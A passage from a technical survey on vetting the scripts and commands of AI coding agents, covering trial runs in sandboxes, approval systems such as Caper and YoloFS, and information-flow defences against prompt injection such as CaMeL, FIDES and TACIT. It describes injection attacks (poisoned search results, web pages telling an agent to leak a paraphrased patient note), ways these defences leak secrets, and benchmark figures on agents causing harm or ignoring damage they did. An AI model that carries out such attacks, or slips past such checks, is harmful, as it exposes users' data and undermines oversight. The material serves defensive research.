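6. **Record what matched, and when.** Mazhar and colleagues built a tool that keeps a "safe list" of calls on which the emulator and the cloud have agreed. It stores whole sequences with their parameters, because some differences appear only when calls come in a certain order. Repeating the comparison regularly limits version drift.
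7. **Mark everything else as unverified.** The report to the approver should attach the mark to the verdict and not hide it in an appendix.

Requests that change something can't go through this procedure safely unless the service offers a test account. For the invoice script, the report might contain:

| Request | Stub's reply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices for `2026-11`, all pages | 212 invoices on three pages | Matched the real service on 1 December |
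| Invoices for a month with none | Empty list, no `next` | Matched the real service on 1 December |
| Invoices for an empty month | Error with no `invoices` field | **Unverified** |
| Post to the auditors | Accepted | **Unverified**, because a test would send data |

The verdict would then read: "The script can't delete the whole archive, provided that the billing service returns an error for an empty month (unverified)." The approver can check this condition by sending one read-only request with `month` left empty. If the service returns an empty list instead of an error, the script must not run until the agent adds the date check.

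## Trial runs in a disposable environment

The command `make clean && make` runs Make, a common build tool, to delete old build files and recompile a project. What `clean` deletes depends on the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which an agent proposes this same command. In one, `clean` deletes only the `build` folder, while in the other it deletes the source code and the folder that holds the project's history. An approver who sees only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

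The approver could read the Makefile, but it may call other scripts or a compiled program. A trial run executes the command in a disposable copy of its environment, so it needs no stub for `make` and no analyser for the languages that the project's tools use.

### The steps of a trial run

1. Take a snapshot of the environment.
2. Cut the network, or route it through a proxy, a program that stands between the script and the outside world.
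3. Run the script once under a tracer such as `strace`, which logs *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. Hold back the script's output from the agent, since it may contain secrets.
4. Compare the files before and after.
5. Condense the log and the comparison into a short list of effects.
6. Decide whether those effects fit what the user asked for.
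7. If they do, keep the changed files and give the agent the output. If they don't, restore the snapshot and tell the agent why.

Steps 3 and 4 detect different things. Comparing the files shows every lasting change but not what the script read, while the log includes reads and attempted connections.

*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, by Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, describes a simple way to do a trial run with a Linux command called `try`. It uses an overlay, which shows a program the real files but diverts its changes to a temporary folder. In the paper's example, a language model writes a script to clean up its own folder, with the same fault as the Steam updater. When the user runs `try sh delete.sh`, the tool lists `/home`, `/etc` and other folders as deleted and lets the user apply all, some or none of the changes. `try` can also cut off network access.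 Lamprou and colleagues designed it for everyday mistakes, not for hostile programs written to get around it.

### Caper's effects report

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, carries out all seven steps for each shell command that a coding agent proposes. The agent works in a Docker container (an isolated environment with its own files) that has no network access.

A typical command produces 62.5 KB of log, mostly from routine work such as loading libraries. Caper measures this background activity when the container starts and subtracts it from the log. It keeps lasting file changes, connection attempts and output. For each connection or piece of output, it also lists the files that the same process had read earlier. This shows that the data could have come from those files, but not that it did. The report always includes reads of credential files, without the secrets themselves, and the changed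 lines in small text files. It is at most 8 KB long and includes a count of any events Caper left out.

One project in the tests has a script called `check-deps.py`, whose name suggests a harmless dependency check. According to the effects report, it read the secrets file `.env`, printed 165 bytes and tried to make outside connections, which the container blocked. It changed no files, so a comparison of files alone would have found nothing.

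The approver is a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It receives the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the effects report, and either allows the command or blocks it with a reason. Its instructions are not to obey any text inside the report and not to treat a lack of network activity as proof of safety.

Telling the agent why a command was blocked helps it find another way to do the task. In one task, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which would also have dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, so the approver blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

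### Results on SABER and on hidden harm

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides 716 tasks in which an agent gets a legitimate request in a realistic project folder. In some tasks, a project file or a tool's output contains hostile instructions. In others, there is no attacker, but the agent can choose a dangerous shortcut, or something in the folder, such as a README, shows that the request is unsafe to carry out. The possible harms fall into eight categories, including leaked information, destroyed data and weakened access controls. SABER uses rules to check the agent's commands and the resulting changes, and a language model to detect harm that the rules miss.

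Hu and colleagues tested 13 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, caused harm in 54.7% of the runs in which it did useful or harmful work. The models did worst on tasks with warnings in the project folder, where the harm rate averaged 82.5%.

Wu and colleagues used the 682 SABER tasks that need only a shell and corrected mistakes in the scoring. For example, the original rules could count a search for the text `scp` as a use of the file-copying program `scp`. The corrections lowered every system's harm rate. Caper also had the lowest harm rate under the original scoring, at 9.0%, compared with 16.0% for Claude Code's auto mode.

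The other set, YoloFS-Ext, hides the harm inside a tool. The user asks the agent to do something ordinary, such as deploying a project, by running a given tool. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. The tool may be a readable script, a Makefile that calls a script, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a *twin* with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so an approver that blocks the twin's command has made a mistake.

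The agent in every row below was the model GLM-5.3-Flash:

| Approval system | SABER: harmed | SABER: completed safely | Hidden harm: harmed | Hidden harm: completed safely | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, OpenAI's safety classifier | 18.6% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
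| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

CARE, which scores the text of a command, blocked the command in 2.0% of the dangerous tasks and 2.0% of their harmless twins. Auto mode blocked it in 3.9% of each. Neither approver could distinguish a dangerous tool from its twin. Caper blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and in only one of the 102 twins.

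Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier model with GPT-5.6 Luna, so the comparison doesn't test auto mode as Anthropic supplies it. The replacement does make the comparison between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code fairer, because both use the same agent and the same approver model.

Each system attempted each task only once, but the gap on hidden harm is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for Caper's 7.8% runs from 4.0% to 14.7%, while the interval for YoloFS, the next-best existing system, starts at 26.7%. On SABER's deletion tasks, Caper trailed by a single task in each of two categories. It let through harm in 10.6% of the tasks about destroying files, against 8.5% for CARE, and in 14.3% of those about destroying data, against 13.0% for auto mode.

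Caper also interrupts the agent often. On SABER, it blocked 23.7% of all commands and at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks, and the share of tasks completed safely fell from 57.4% to 48.6%. Every SABER task contains a danger, so many of these blocks may have been justified. Caper's rate of needless blocks in ordinary work is unknown, because SABER has no harmless versions of its tasks for comparison and the 1.0% figure comes from small projects with one tool each.

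In the hidden-harm tasks, the agent writes a short command, but the damage comes from a tool that was already in the project. Text-based approvers might do better on scripts that the agent has written itself, like the invoice script, because they can read those in full.

### Observed and predicted effects

Since a trial run takes extra machinery, Wu and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict the effects instead. GPT-5.6 Luna read the command and the files it refers to, following references up to three levels deep, and wrote down what it expected to happen. The approver then received this prediction in place of the effects report:

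| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks harmed | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, with observed effects but no changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |

The approver let harm through in four tasks when it was given predictions and in eight when it was given observations, a difference that could be chance. But with predictions it also blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twins, as many as it did with no information about effects. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain. Some of these blocks were unavoidable, because the model couldn't read compiled programs and the approver blocked every twin that contained one. But it also blocked 46.2% of the twins whose tool was a single readable script.

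The experiment tested predictions by a language model, not those from abstract interpretation or symbolic execution. A proof that a script can delete only one folder might reassure an approver as much as an observation does.

Showing the changed lines matters when a tool overwrites a file, because a list of files makes a deletion obvious but shows an overwrite only as a change in size. Without the changed lines, the number of overwriting tasks that ended in harm rose from 3 to 10.

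The approver did best when it saw only the command and the observed effects, letting through 1.0% of the harm and blocking no twins. The hidden damage in these tasks is never part of the request, so the approver hardly needs the request to recognise it. In ordinary work the approver does need the request, because the user may have asked for the deletion that the report lists.

A good report doesn't make up for a weak approver. With a less capable model as the approver, reporting observed effects reduced the share of twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

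Caper's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, about the same as without a report. The snapshot, tracing and comparison added about 0.5 seconds if the approver allowed the command, and 1.5 seconds if Caper had to restore the snapshot. With about ten commands per task, the total is very roughly 40 seconds. A SABER task cost $0.019 in model fees with Caper, $0.017 with the same approver but no report, and $0.006 with no approver, so the approver accounts for most of the extra cost. However, the test commands were short, and a script that takes an hour to run also takes an hour in a trial.

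### Reviewing the changes afterwards

In Caper, a separate approver decides before the agent sees any result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, which lets the agent see its changes and undo them before the user reviews them. YoloFS is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files, takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent a list of what changed. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot, but it can't commit changes to the real files. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to commit them.

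Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command has hidden destructive effects. Claude Code detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job. In one of them, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. Claude Code detected the deletion but treated it as normal deployment behaviour. The real files were safe in all 11 tasks because nobody had committed the changes, but in those three the user would have had to catch the damage.

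In Wu and colleagues' larger test, the agent went back to an earlier snapshot in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Three of those 66 tasks ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it never went back. The 35.3% harm rate for YoloFS thus mostly reflects how often the agent failed to recognise a problem. The rate also counts damage that a user could still have rejected before committing the changes, so it overstates the harm YoloFS would allow with a careful user.

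An agent may be a poor judge of damage it has just caused. Zhong and colleagues also studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 68% of the reports that made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 40% of the reports where the outcome for the files was known, the files could not be recovered.

Acting first and checking later is an older idea. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than the code that produced it. GoEX pairs each action with one that reverses it, such as deleting a Slack message after sending it. Developers can supply these pairs, or a language model can propose them. For files and databases, GoEX can test a proposed pair in a container first, or it can rely on saved versions and database transactions, which are more dependable. When an action can't be undone,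 GoEX limits what the agent can do, for instance by letting it read email but not send any. Patil and colleagues also suggested that online services should offer a "dry run" mode that previews a request without carrying it out. If the auditors' service had one, a trial of the invoice script could post invoices without delivering them.

### Effects that no snapshot can reverse

If a script sends the billing token to a stranger, restoring a snapshot changes only the department's files, and the stranger still has a copy of the token. The department can cancel the token, but it can't reverse whatever the stranger did with it before then. If the script also sends an invoice, the department can't cancel the names and bank details in it.

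A tool therefore has to stop such an effect before it happens. Caper does this by cutting off network access. YoloFS can ask the user before a program reads a sensitive file, because a read can't be undone. On SABER, harm was slightly more common with YoloFS than with no approval at all (21.2% against 19.7%), which Wu and colleagues attribute to leaked credentials. But the gap is small enough to be chance, and their reproduction of YoloFS never blocked anything, so the test left out the protection designed for this case.

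### Running the invoice script

With the network off, the invoice script fails at its first call because `requests.get` can't reach the billing service. The script stops with an error before it counts any invoices. The effects report would list a failed connection and no changes to the archive. The report would be the same whether `month` is `2026-11` or empty, so the approver would learn nothing about the deletion from it.

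The trial run could also miss that the script reads a secret. Python already holds the environment variables in memory, so reading `BILLING_TOKEN` makes no system call, and the script stops before it can send the token. An approver should treat a trial that stops this early as unfinished.

The script can't get any further unless something answers its requests. Replies can be simulated, with all the weaknesses of stubs, or a proxy can pass on selected requests. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose proxy holds each request and records its destination and, where it can, its contents. The system then checks everything the command has done so far against a policy, and either forwards the request or drops it.

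| Network | What the invoice script does in the trial | What the approver still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Fails at its first request | Everything after that request |
| Simulated replies | Runs to the end on invented invoices | Whether the real service would reply in the same way |
| Proxy that forwards permitted requests | Runs on real invoices, using the real token | What the script would do with other replies |

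A proxy suits this script fairly well because the requests to the billing service only read data, and the token goes to the service that issued it. If the approver runs a trial with an empty `month`, the billing service returns its real response. If that response is an empty list, the script deletes the staged copy of the archive. The approver then sees the whole folder in the list of deletions, while the original is untouched.

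The posts to the auditors are different because they can't be undone once the proxy has forwarded them. If a script sends data and then does something the policy forbids, rejecting the later action doesn't recall the data. The invoice script can't post invoices and then delete a folder, because it deletes a folder only if it found no invoices to post.

Proxies also have trouble with encrypted traffic. Tether can currently read the contents of encrypted web requests only when they go to an emulated service. To read requests to other services, a proxy would have to decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic.

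### What a single run leaves out

Each trial run follows only one path through the script, so an approver may need several runs, with inputs that symbolic execution can supply. Sistla and colleagues point out that some questions need several runs by definition. For example, to find out whether a script's output depends on a secret, an approver would have to compare runs with different secrets.

A script may also behave differently depending on the time, chance or its environment, including whether it is being tested. An ordinary script might delete old files only on the first day of the month.

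Some effects occur only after the trial ends. A script can start a background process that keeps running after the script ends, or add a command that will run when the machine next starts. Tether pauses background processes until it has reached a verdict, but its tracer stops when the main command ends, so a cautious policy has to forbid background processes. Caper's approver is instructed to look for changes that set up later actions, but it can detect only the new start-up entry, not what the entry will eventually do.

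The disposable copy can also differ from the real environment. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that SABER's containers don't fully reproduce cloud permissions, long-running services or machines with several users. A deletion that fails in a container for lack of permission might succeed on the department's server.

### The gap between check and run

Suppose an approver tests `make clean` on a copy of a project, finds that it deletes only `build`, and then runs it on the real project. If someone has changed the Makefile in the meantime, the real run can delete something else. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. Any check that comes before a separate run has this problem, including a proof about a script that the agent later edits.

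Caper runs the command only once. If the approver allows it, the container keeps the local files exactly as the trial left them, so the changes the approver saw are the ones that take effect, even if the script makes random choices.

Overlays and staging can still leave conflicting edits when several people or agents use the same files. If a colleague edits a file while an agent's version of it is waiting for review, someone has to reconcile the two versions before committing. Zhong and colleagues leave such conflicts to other tools.

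Committing the tested state is also wrong if the trial used simulated replies. Suppose a stub returns an empty list for November, and the invoice script deletes the staged copy of that month's folder. If the approver commits the result, the department loses real files because of an invented reply. The script has to run again with the real service, whose reply may be different, so the new run may not do what the trial did.

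An agent can reduce this problem by splitting the work into two scripts. The first fetches the month's invoices and saves them to a file, without permission to delete anything. The second reads that file and deletes the month's folder if the list is empty. The second script needs no network, so the approver can test it on the real data and commit exactly the changes the trial made. An invoice that arrives between the two scripts would still go unnoticed.

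## Tracking secrets and personal data through a script

A trial run can show that a script read a secret and then contacted a server, but not whether it sent the secret to that server. To find out, an analyser can use *taint tracking*, or *information-flow analysis*, which attaches a label to each piece of sensitive data and passes the label on to everything the script computes from it.

### Labels and how they combine

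A *source* is a place where sensitive or untrusted data enters a script, such as the line that reads `BILLING_TOKEN`. A *sink* is a place where data can leave the script or cause harm, such as `requests.post` or `shutil.rmtree`. A *taint* is a label recording which source a piece of data came from. The analyser warns when data reaches a sink where its label is not allowed.

Dorothy Denning gave the method its mathematical form in 1976, in a lattice model of secure information flow. The model orders labels from less to more restrictive. When a script combines two values, the result gets the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that covers both. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists her model among the foundations of research on tracing what agents do.

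The simplest set of labels is "public" and "secret". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes a finer scheme, in which a label is the set of people or services that may read the data. The join of two labels is then their intersection. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. A script may send data with label *S* to recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*.

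Labels can also record trust. Anything computed from untrusted data is labelled untrusted, so an analyser can warn that `month`, which comes from outside the invoice script, reaches `rmtree`. The warning remains if the agent adds the date check, because the check doesn't change where the string came from. Someone has to configure the analyser to treat strings that pass the check as safe.

### What leaves the invoice script

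Suppose the department lets only the billing service read the token, only the billing service and finance staff read invoices, and anyone read the month.

| Data sent | Who may read it | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token and month | Billing service | Billing service | Allowed |
| Complete invoice | Finance staff, billing service | Auditors | Flagged |

The token leaves the script only in requests to the billing API, because no other statement uses `auth`. The warning about invoices is correct under these rules, even though the department asked for a report to be sent to the auditors. It also gives the approver a reason to ask whether the auditors need names and bank details or only an invoice number and an amount.

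Both rows are *explicit flows*, in which the script passes on the data itself or something computed from it. In an *implicit flow*, the data determines what the script does, so an observer can infer something about the data from the script's actions. The test `invoice["amount"] > 10_000` creates an implicit flow. Even if every post were blank, the auditors could count the posts and learn how many invoices were above $10,000. With a list of all invoice numbers, they could also infer that each invoice they didn't receive was for $10,000 or less.

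To detect implicit flows, an analyser keeps a label for the current point in the script, which is the join of the labels of all the tests that determined whether the script would get there. Inside the `if`, this label includes the invoice's label, so the analyser would flag even a blank post.

### Noninterference

A script satisfies *noninterference* if nothing an observer can see depends on data that the observer may not read. Let *s* and *t* be two starting states of a script *P*, including the replies it will receive. Write *s* ∼ *t* if they agree on everything the observer may read, and use the same sign for results that look the same to the observer. Noninterference requires that, for all *s* and *t*,

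*s* ∼ *t* ⟹ *P*(*s*) ∼ *P*(*t*)

The invoice script violates noninterference when the auditors are the observer, as would any script that did what the department asked. If two months differ only in one invoice, which is for $9,000 in the first month and $11,000 in the second, the auditors receive one more post in the second month.

The script does satisfy the condition for the token, because if the token changes and the billing replies stay the same, the auditors receive the same posts.

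Many proofs establish only a *termination-insensitive* version of noninterference, which compares two runs only if both finish. A script that satisfies it can still reveal something about a secret by crashing or running forever. The definition must also change for scripts that call a language model, because the same input can lead to different results. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) therefore compares the probabilities of the results. It defines a small programming language for agents and gives a machine-checked proof that every program in the language, including programs that generate and run code, satisfies this version of noninterference.

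### When everything looks secret

A service could repeat anything it receives in its reply. Costa and colleagues therefore give the result of a call the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data it may read. In the invoice script, each request contains the token, which only the billing service may read, so the whole reply gets the token's label. The label then spreads through the rest of the script:

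| Part of the script | With the cautious rule | If replies never contain the token |
|---|---|---|
| `reply`, `invoice`, `page` and `count` | Only the billing service may read them | Finance staff may read them too |
| Post to the auditors | Flagged as a possible leak of the token and the invoice | Flagged as a leak of the invoice |
| Deletion of the month's folder | Flagged, because finance staff can see that the folder is gone | Allowed |

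With the cautious rule, nearly everything is labelled secret after one request, so even a page number gets the same label as the token. Security researchers call this *label creep*.

The usual remedy is a declared exception, which relaxes a label at a stated point. The third column shows the result if the approver declares that billing replies never contain or reveal the token. A second exception could allow the auditors to receive any invoice above $10,000, which would remove the last warning. The analyser doesn't check whether either exception is justified. If the billing service included the request's headers in an error message, the first exception would be wrong, and the analyser could miss a leak of the token.

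A reviewer therefore has to be able to find every exception. In Garby and colleagues' language, a program can relax a label only through an explicit `endorse` instruction. They prove that relaxing trust labels this way preserves the guarantee about secrets.

### Tracking labels during the run

An analyser can work out the labels from the script's text, which covers every path but approximates values, as abstract interpretation does. An interpreter can instead track the labels while the script runs, which gives exact values for a single path, as a trial run does.

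An interpreter can also miss an implicit flow through a branch that the script doesn't take. Garby and colleagues illustrate this with a classic example by Fenton, adapted here to an invoice:

```python
small, large = True, True
if invoice["amount"] > 10_000:
    small = False
if small:
    large = False
if large:
    requests.post(OUTSIDE_URL, json="large")
```

If the invoice is for $25,000, `small` becomes false and gets a secret label. The script then skips `large = False`, so `large` stays true and public, and the script sends the post. If the invoice is for $500, the script skips `small = False`, so both variables stay public. It then sets `large` to false and sends nothing. The outsider learns whether the invoice is large, even though the last test uses only data labeled public in both runs.

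An analyser that reads the script's text examines both sides of each branch, labels `small` and `large` as secret, and flags the post. An interpreter can prevent the leak by stopping the script whenever a test on secret data leads to a change in a public variable. Stopping can still reveal one bit of information, that the amount was above $10,000.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks labels while running a program that a model has written. Its main purpose is to stop *prompt injection*, in which hostile text in an email or web page gives the agent new instructions. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe the design:

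1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may use it.
3. If the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels of the arguments with that tool's policy.

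As in Meijer's mail example, hostile text arrives after the program is fixed, so it cannot add a step. It can still change a value, such as the recipient of an email, and the policy check is meant to catch such changes.

The planner also has to know the structure of each reply in advance. The invoice script likewise expects fields named `invoices` and `next`. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that reasonable performance required adding the structure of each tool's results to its description.

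The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, with attacks hidden in the data. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a later run of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but it completed 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The researchers ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

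The number of tasks CaMeL completes also depends heavily on the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the original CaMeL paper showing that CaMeL completed 74.3% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini and 1.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Garby and colleagues found that turning on the policy checks halved the number of banking tasks that CaMeL completed. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median task with CaMeL required 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

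CaMeL doesn't fully stop implicit flows. It blocks a tool call placed directly inside a branch that tests secret data, but Garby and colleagues show that it misses the leak through an untaken branch. They also describe a leak through the ordinary Python loop that restarts a program after the policy blocks it. Each blocked run can reveal one bit about a secret, and because CaMeL doesn't track the loop, an attacker can repeat the process until they have the whole secret.

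Tallam and Miller add that the number of times a loop runs can reveal a secret. In the invoice script, anyone who can count the requests learns how many pages of invoices the month has. Tallam and Miller suggest capping such loops or combining calls. For example, a single post containing all the large invoices would hide their number from someone who can only count requests.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, tracks data in an agent that calls tools one at a time, so there is no complete script to check. It gives each piece of data one label for secrecy and one for trust. If a tool returns data that is more restricted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

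This works for "send my last three emails to a colleague", because the model doesn't have to read the emails. For "if one of them asks for a meeting, create it", the agent must learn whether any of them does. FIDES has an isolated model read the emails and answer only yes or no. A policy can then accept the answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because a hostile email can influence only one bit.

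Before a tool call that has consequences, FIDES can require that no untrusted data influenced the choice of call or its arguments. Before a call that sends data, it can require that every recipient may read the data. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack, using GPT-4o:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
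| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With the checks, none succeeded against either agent, after the researchers removed cases that AgentDojo misjudged. The security therefore comes from the checks, while the hidden variables let the agent complete more tasks despite them. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, used the variables better and raised completion on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

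The perfect security score is partly due to how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a real approver doesn't know future attacks in advance. Some of the lost tasks were unavoidable, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

FIDES tracks explicit flows and deliberately leaves out implicit ones. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would forbid almost any publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret. FIDES would therefore flag the invoices sent to the auditors but not the information revealed by the number of posts.

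### Checking flows before the run

Some recent systems check how data flows through model-written code before it runs. In *ACE* (2025), a model writes a plan in restricted Python without seeing which apps the user has installed, so a malicious app can't influence the plan. The system then chooses an app for each step and checks that the app is cleared for the data it would receive. In one example, a plan loads bank details and emails them. The details are labeled "financial" and the email app is cleared only for "personal" data, so ACE rejects the plan.

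None of the 1,054 attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark succeeded against ACE, and its best combination of models completed 75.2% of the tasks. The attack result is weak evidence for the flow check, however, because ACE never lets a language model read an app's output, which is enough on its own to stop these attacks. The check also misses leaks from any source that users forget to label.

Odersky and colleagues rely on a compiler instead. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes in Scala 3, a language whose compiler can track *capabilities*, values that give access to something such as a file or the network. Secret data arrives in a wrapper, and the agent's code can process it only with functions that have no capabilities:

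```scala
val secret = readClassified("key.txt")
secret.map(s => s.length)          // accepted, and the result stays wrapped
secret.map(s => report.write(s))   // rejected before the run
```

The same rule blocks implicit flows like the one in the invoice script, because a test on a wrapped amount has to run inside such a function, where the code can't send a post. The department would have to add two trusted functions as declared exceptions, one that may send large invoices to the auditors and one that sends the token only to the billing API.

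Odersky and colleagues tested two models on 131 attempts each to extract secrets from a software project. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 tasks that directly asked for them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2. On AgentDojo, TACIT stopped nearly every attack, as CaMeL did, but with o4-mini it completed fewer tasks:

| AgentDojo tasks completed with o4-mini | CaMeL | TACIT |
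|---|---|---|
| Banking | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 74.3% | 68.6% |

The researchers call these results comparable, which overstates how close they are on the office tasks. The agents had little trouble with Scala itself. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the compiler rejected at most 8% of their code, and one or two retries were usually enough. TACIT can't check what an external command does, and a program can still leak information through how long it takes to run. *LACUNA* (2026) uses the same kind of compiler check on code that a model inserts into a larger program. The compiler rejects code that tries to keep access to a file beyond the part of the program that granted it.

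These systems all restrict the language. In ordinary code, the link between a source and a sink is often hard to recover. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents AgentSecGraph, an analyser for agent applications. In 67 public repositories, it listed 23,866 operations that could affect security, such as running a command or writing a file. It found a link from a source to 41.15% of them, and a possible safeguard for 12.88%. The 41.15% isn't a detection rate, because some of the other operations may have no sensitive source. AgentSecGraph traces mostly local assignments, and Cui treats its links as evidence rather than proof. The study covers the software that agents are built from, and scripts that agents write during a task could be easier or harder to trace.

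### Checking summaries of library functions

To trace data through `requests.get`, an analyser needs a summary of which inputs can reach which outputs. These summaries, like command specifications, are slow to write by hand, and computing them for a large library can take hours. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026) describes a method from Amazon Web Services in which a language model proposes the summary and a symbolic algorithm tries to prove that it omits no flows.

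One of their examples is a function in the language Go that receives a web request and a logger. It parses the request, logs it, and returns an error if parsing fails. The language model proposes a single flow, from the request to the logger. The checker then has to rule out the other three possible flows:

| Flow to rule out | How the checker does it |
|---|---|
| Request to returned value | The function returns either nothing or a fixed error text |
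| Logger to returned value | The same reason |
| Logger to request | The logging code never modifies the request |

The first two proofs only require a quick check of the returned value. For the third, the checker has to examine the functions that this one calls, but only to determine whether they can modify the request, so it doesn't have to analyse the complicated parsing code in detail. A precise summary takes more work to check, because it leaves more flows to rule out, but it prevents false alarms later.

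Kishor and colleagues tested 97 summaries in six large Go codebases and proved them sound for 93% of the methods they covered. With the summaries, their analyser proved nine security properties that it had previously run out of time on, without raising more false alarms. The proofs assume that the program doesn't use certain unsafe features and that parallel threads don't interfere with each other's data. The checker has to repeat the proofs whenever the application changes.

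The method ignores implicit flows. In the example, the function returns an error exactly when the parsed request is empty, so the returned value reveals whether the request was empty, but the checker still treats that value as clean. Such a check also couldn't prove that a billing reply never contains the token, because the reply comes from a service whose code the department doesn't have.

### When data passes through a language model

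Suppose the agent extends the invoice script so that a language model summarises each month for the staff newsletter. The summary might contain only a total, or it might name a customer who hasn't paid. The label records that the model read the invoices, but not what the summary contains. The analyser therefore blocks even a harmless total if it keeps the label, but can let the customer's name leak if it drops it.

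FIDES labels a model's answer with the join of the labels on everything the model has read. According to Odersky and colleagues, CaMeL loses a value's label once the value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. TACIT lets only a trusted local model read secret data and keeps that model's answer in the wrapper. The user can read the answer, but the agent sees only asterisks.

Remote services cause the same problem. If the auditors' service stores an invoice and another script fetches it a week later, the invoice arrives without its label unless the service stored the label too.

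Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to reconstruct such flows after the run. Their system, NeuroTaint, reads the complete log, including the model's recorded reasoning, and looks for three kinds of flow:

- *Rewritten content.* In one test, a web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, but to paraphrase it. NeuroTaint compares meanings as well as exact words, so it can connect the paraphrase to the note.
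- *Changed decisions.* A poisoned search result persuades an agent to send its findings to an outside server. The data sent needn't contain any of the search result's text. NeuroTaint replaces the result with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have made the call.
- *Stored data.* An agent saves a financial forecast in one session and copies it into a report days later. NeuroTaint saves the label with the forecast, so it can trace the report back to its source.

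NeuroTaint's developers tested it on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they built based on 20 agent frameworks. NeuroTaint had a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5%, for an F1 score of 0.928, while FIDES had an F1 score of 0.522. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because the benchmark was designed around the three kinds of flow that it looks for. FIDES also has a different job, which is to decide whether to allow a call before it takes effect.

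NeuroTaint works only after the agent has acted, so it can't stop a leak. But an approver could use it on the log of a trial run in which stubs kept the data from leaving.

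## Bounding time, calls and spending

Even if a script sends data only to approved recipients, an approver needs to know how many requests it will make, because each one takes time and may cost money. Nothing in the invoice script's text limits that number. A *static bound* is an upper limit on a script's time, calls or spending that an analyser derives from the script's text, usually as a formula in the inputs.

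### From single operations to a formula

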